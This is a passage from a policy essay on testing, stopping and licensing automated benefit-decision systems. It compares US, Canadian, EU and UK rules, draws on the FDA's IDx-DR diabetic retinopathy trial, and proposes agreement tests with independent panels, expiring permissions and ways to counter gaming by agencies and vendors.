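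M-25-21 requires agencies to run tests that reflect "expected real-world outcomes". An agency that predicts which bridges need repair can do this because engineers can inspect the bridges later, but nothing that happens later will show whether Ada's excuse was good. The memorandum also requires an agency to compare a system's expected benefits with those of its existing process, and to have someone in the agency who did not help develop the system review the assessment. An agency could meet these last two requirements with figures on cost and speed.

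An agency could also run an agreement test under the same heading. The memorandum directs agencies without access to a vendor's model to query the system and observe the output, which is all the access they need to compare it with a panel. Its procurement advice also encourages agencies to check that vendors have not trained their systems on the test data.

Canada requires tests for unintended bias. From level II, at least one outside expert must review the system, and level IV requires two. The department must publish the review or a summary before the system goes into use. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* allows experts from universities, advocacy groups or labour unions, and recommends consulting groups that the system affects. These people could make up a good panel, but the directive has them review the system rather than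 judge a sample of cases.

Article 22 and its British replacement do not require an accuracy test. The preamble to the GDPR says that organisations should use suitable statistical methods and minimise errors, but a preamble is not binding by itself. Both laws also impose general duties to keep personal data accurate and to assess risky processing in advance. An office can meet those duties even if its system takes a fully accurate file and returns a verdict that no caseworker would give.

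### When agencies have to stop

M-25-21 has the clearest stopping rule of the six. If a high-impact use does not comply with the minimum practices, the agency "must safely discontinue" it. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply.

FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the deadline in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on the required practices for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, although its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review.

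Other agencies exempted systems by reclassifying them. The Department of Energy changed the listing of two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. The agency that wants to use a system also decides whether the rule covers it, though these changes may well be correct, since an office assistant or a filing system is seldom the main basis for a decision about someone's rights.

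Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, did not answer FedScoop or post an updated inventory. Homeland Security was using a face-matching app called Mobile Fortify to identify people during law enforcement operations. FedScoop found no sign that anyone had switched the app off because of the missed deadline.

An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement after concluding that it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days, publish a summary and review the waiver every year. FedScoop found hardly any waivers in use. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices, but the memorandum does not specify a maximum size or length.

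A more basic weakness is that the rule mostly concerns procedure. An American agency using the invented office's system could test it, record the 35 misses, have a colleague review the assessment and have an official sign to accept the risk. It would then have followed these steps and could keep using the system. The memorandum separately directs agencies to plan to suspend high-impact AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level", but the agency decides what level is appropriate.

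In Europe, outsiders have more power to stop a system. Data protection regulators can ban a use of personal data and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The British regulator can also order an organisation to stop. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a supplier that has reason to think its system breaks the rules will have to repair, withdraw, disable or recall it. An office that has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights will have to suspend its use.

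The regulator could use these powers against a system that contradicts verdicts people agree on, but someone would first have to persuade it that the contradictions make the processing unlawful or dangerous. No European or British rule sets the number of contradictions that would be enough.

### What the person judged can demand

In Britain, Ada could ask for information about the decision, present her side, including what happened with the electricity supplier, contest the decision, and have a person review it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a consultation draft, says the reviewer should have the training and authority to change the result, and should consider both the original facts and any new evidence. Checking random decisions does not satisfy the duty to provide human review, because Ada must be able to start the review herself.

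The office would have up to a month to respond, or three months if the request was complex. The Act doesn't require it to keep paying her in the meantime. She would also have the ordinary right to ask the benefits department to reconsider a penalty and then to appeal to a tribunal, but that takes time too.

The regulator's draft advises organisations to track how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes may indicate a fault. This is useful evidence, but it misses people who never ask for a review. The invented office's system wrongly penalises 1,120 people each year. If a quarter of them asked for a review and won, the office would record 280 reversals while 840 wrongful penalties stood. Huq points out that money and education help determine who appeals, which suggests that those 840 would include many of the people least able to afford the loss.

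In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the final guidance as forthcoming. Ministers can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations defining what counts as meaningful human involvement. If they set the standard low, an office could avoid the safeguards by having a clerk glance at each output.

European law gives similar rights to review when a decision rests on a contract or consent. When it rests on a statute, that statute must protect people's interests. In 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. It held that people can demand an understandable explanation of how an organisation actually used their data to reach the result. A company cannot meet this demand by handing over a formula or simply claiming that the method is a trade secret.

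M-25-21 tells agencies to offer timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", but it creates no rights for the public. A claimant who receives no review therefore cannot sue under it, although other laws on benefits may help her. In Canada, a person refused a benefit by a system with more than a minor impact is entitled to an explanation in plain language. California offers the strongest remedy of the six. Patients whose insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary can ask independent doctors to review the refusal, and the insurer must accept the result.

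### The first autonomous diagnostic device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already requires evidence before it lets some machines replace an expert's judgment. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, the first device of its kind to give a diagnostic result without a clinician interpreting the image. A nurse or assistant in an ordinary doctor's office photographs the patient's eyes. If the software finds signs of more than mild diabetic retinopathy, it refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise, it recommends that the patient return in 12 months.

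The developer had to show that the device was reasonably safe and effective before selling it. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues, who reported the trial in 2018, decided in advance that the device should detect at least 85 percent of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and clear at least 82.5 percent of people without it (its specificity). They tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the setting where it would be used. Three trained readers graded more detailed photographs of the same eyes without seeing the device's results, and the majority decided the grade.

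The trial produced usable results for 819 patients. Sensitivity was 87.2 percent and specificity was 90.7 percent, so the device met both targets.

Most of this procedure would work in a benefit office. The developer froze the software, used new patients from the right setting, set the targets in advance and compared the device with people who judged independently. Although retinal disease is a physical condition, the trial relied on trained readers to identify it. A regulator has thus accepted majority, not unanimous, human verdicts as the standard for an autonomous system.

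The trial was more lenient than the stopping rule in one respect. The 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true sensitivity could have been below the 85 percent target. An office that required the whole interval to be above the target would have needed more patients or a better device.

The device also missed about one diseased patient in eight, a much higher rate than the invented office's 5 percent. This was easier to accept because, according to the FDA, about half of Americans with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year, and the device could reach them during a routine visit. A positive result also leads to an examination by a specialist, who can correct a false alarm. Neither justification applies to a benefit office that stops a payment automatically.

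### Licensing

Malgieri and Pasquale propose a similar approach for high-risk AI in general. In a 2024 article on licensing, they argue that regulators have relied too much on remedies that come after the harm. A company would need a licence before deploying such a system, and would have to prove that the system is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate for its purpose and open to correction. Until it did, using the system would be unlawful.

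A licence would turn the first claim into law. The authority could attach conditions to the licence or revoke it, and an agency could not decide for itself that its software had passed. But "accurate" needs a definition for tasks settled by people's verdicts, because the authority has no later fact to compare an excuse with. An agreement test supplies that definition, and without it the authority might accept the vendor's figure of 90.5 percent.

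Lobel, who opposes defaults against automation, would object that a licensing authority examines the system and ignores the tired caseworkers it would replace. The authority can answer this by testing the system and the caseworkers on the same files. It should also be able to grant a temporary licence when the current human process is clearly worse.

### What the two claims would add

The two claims would require six additions to these laws. The additions could be conditions of a licence, but a government could also adopt most of them by changing a directive or a procurement contract.

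The first is a published agreement test before the system is used. The agency would file its test plan with an outside body and later publish how many agreed verdicts of each kind the system contradicted, alongside the same figures for fresh caseworkers. In the United States, the budget office could require this as part of the testing M-25-21 already demands. In Europe, the bodies that write technical standards for the AI Act could add it to those standards before December 2027.

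Panels would also have to be independent of the agency and the vendor. A tribunal service or audit office could keep a list of qualified people, draw members at random and hold the test files. The reviewer under M-25-21 works for the agency whose system is under review, which makes it harder to report unfavorable findings.

Permission to use a system should have an expiry date. At present, an agency can generally keep using a system that has satisfied the rules until someone finds a fault. Under an annual permission, the agency would have to produce new evidence to keep the system running, and a change in the governing law would end the permission early. The permission for Australia's cancellation software would have lapsed when the law changed in April 2022, and the agencies would have had to stop using the software or show that it followed the new law.

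Claimants would need to be able to appeal to a person, and their payments would have to continue until that person decides. Continuing the payments would remove the office's financial interest in slow reviews. The reviewer should read the file and the claimant's new evidence before seeing the system's verdict, because people tend to defer to automated advice.

Agencies would also have to report misses while the system is running. The invented office could draw 200 decided cases at random every quarter and have a panel judge them without seeing the results. The panel would agree on a verdict in about 140 of them. If the system still missed 5 percent of those, the panel would find around seven misses, but with a sample this small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 9 percent. Quarterly figures would therefore show only a sharp increase in misses, such as a rise to 21. Combining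 four quarters would narrow the range to between about 3 and 7 percent.

The reports should remain public after a system is retired. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to list a retired use in only one annual inventory. Another agency that considers buying the same product two years later may never learn that it failed. Even basic reporting needs enforcement. The Government Accountability Office found that the Small Business Administration published no AI inventory from 2021 through 2024, although the law required one (MeriTalk, 2026).

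Finally, somebody outside the agency should be able to act on the figures, whether or not the agency agrees that its project has failed. If misses exceeded the ceiling, a regulator could suspend the permission, and if the regulator did nothing, claimants' organisations could ask a court to suspend it.

### Cost, delay and gaming

The burden of testing depends mostly on an office's size. To obtain 300 agreed verdicts, a panel of three and a fresh caseworker would each read about 430 files, for a total of 1,720 readings. The quarterly samples would add 2,400. The total is about a tenth of the 40,000 readings the office did each year before it automated, so most of the savings would remain.

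For an office with 2,000 cases a year, the same tests would take twice as much reading as judging every case by hand, so it should probably keep its caseworkers. Alternatively, several small offices that use the same system and apply the same rule could share a panel, as long as the files come from all of them. The cost of testing is a fair guide to whether automation is worthwhile, because an office that cannot afford to find out how often its software wrongly cuts payments has not really shown that the software saves money.

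Delay is a more serious objection, because a regulator can take years to make a decision that testers could have informed in weeks. The EU postponed its main duties by 16 months, partly because the standards were late. An understaffed licensing authority could similarly keep a good system from people whom human decisions serve badly. The authority should have a deadline for each application, and an agency should be free to run its test on past files while it waits.

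Vendors also update their models often, and repeating the full licensing procedure for every update would be unworkable. If the files have stayed secret and the rule has not changed, the office can test the updated model without convening a new panel, by running it on the same files and comparing its verdicts with those the panel has already given. The office would still have to replace the files regularly, since a vendor that tries enough versions will eventually pass by luck. In medicine, the FDA lets developers make some changes without a new application if they described the changes in advance and follow the approved plan.

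An agency can game the rules before anyone runs a test by calling a system advisory, calling its use a pilot or classifying its impact as low. The SCHUFA ruling is a good answer to the first tactic because it is based on how strongly the decision maker relies on the output. To counter the other two, an outside body should check the impact classification, and the law should limit pilots to a fixed number of people and months.

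Vendors could also build systems that do well on the test and badly elsewhere. Testing on secret files from recent cases makes this difficult, and the quarterly samples would expose a system whose live results were much worse than its test results. An office could still reduce the number of misses by using training or a new guideline to persuade its own staff to judge as the system does, until the panel agreed with it. Panel members drawn from tribunals and advice organisations would be harder to influence, but after some years the system's decisions might partly shape their idea of a good reason too.
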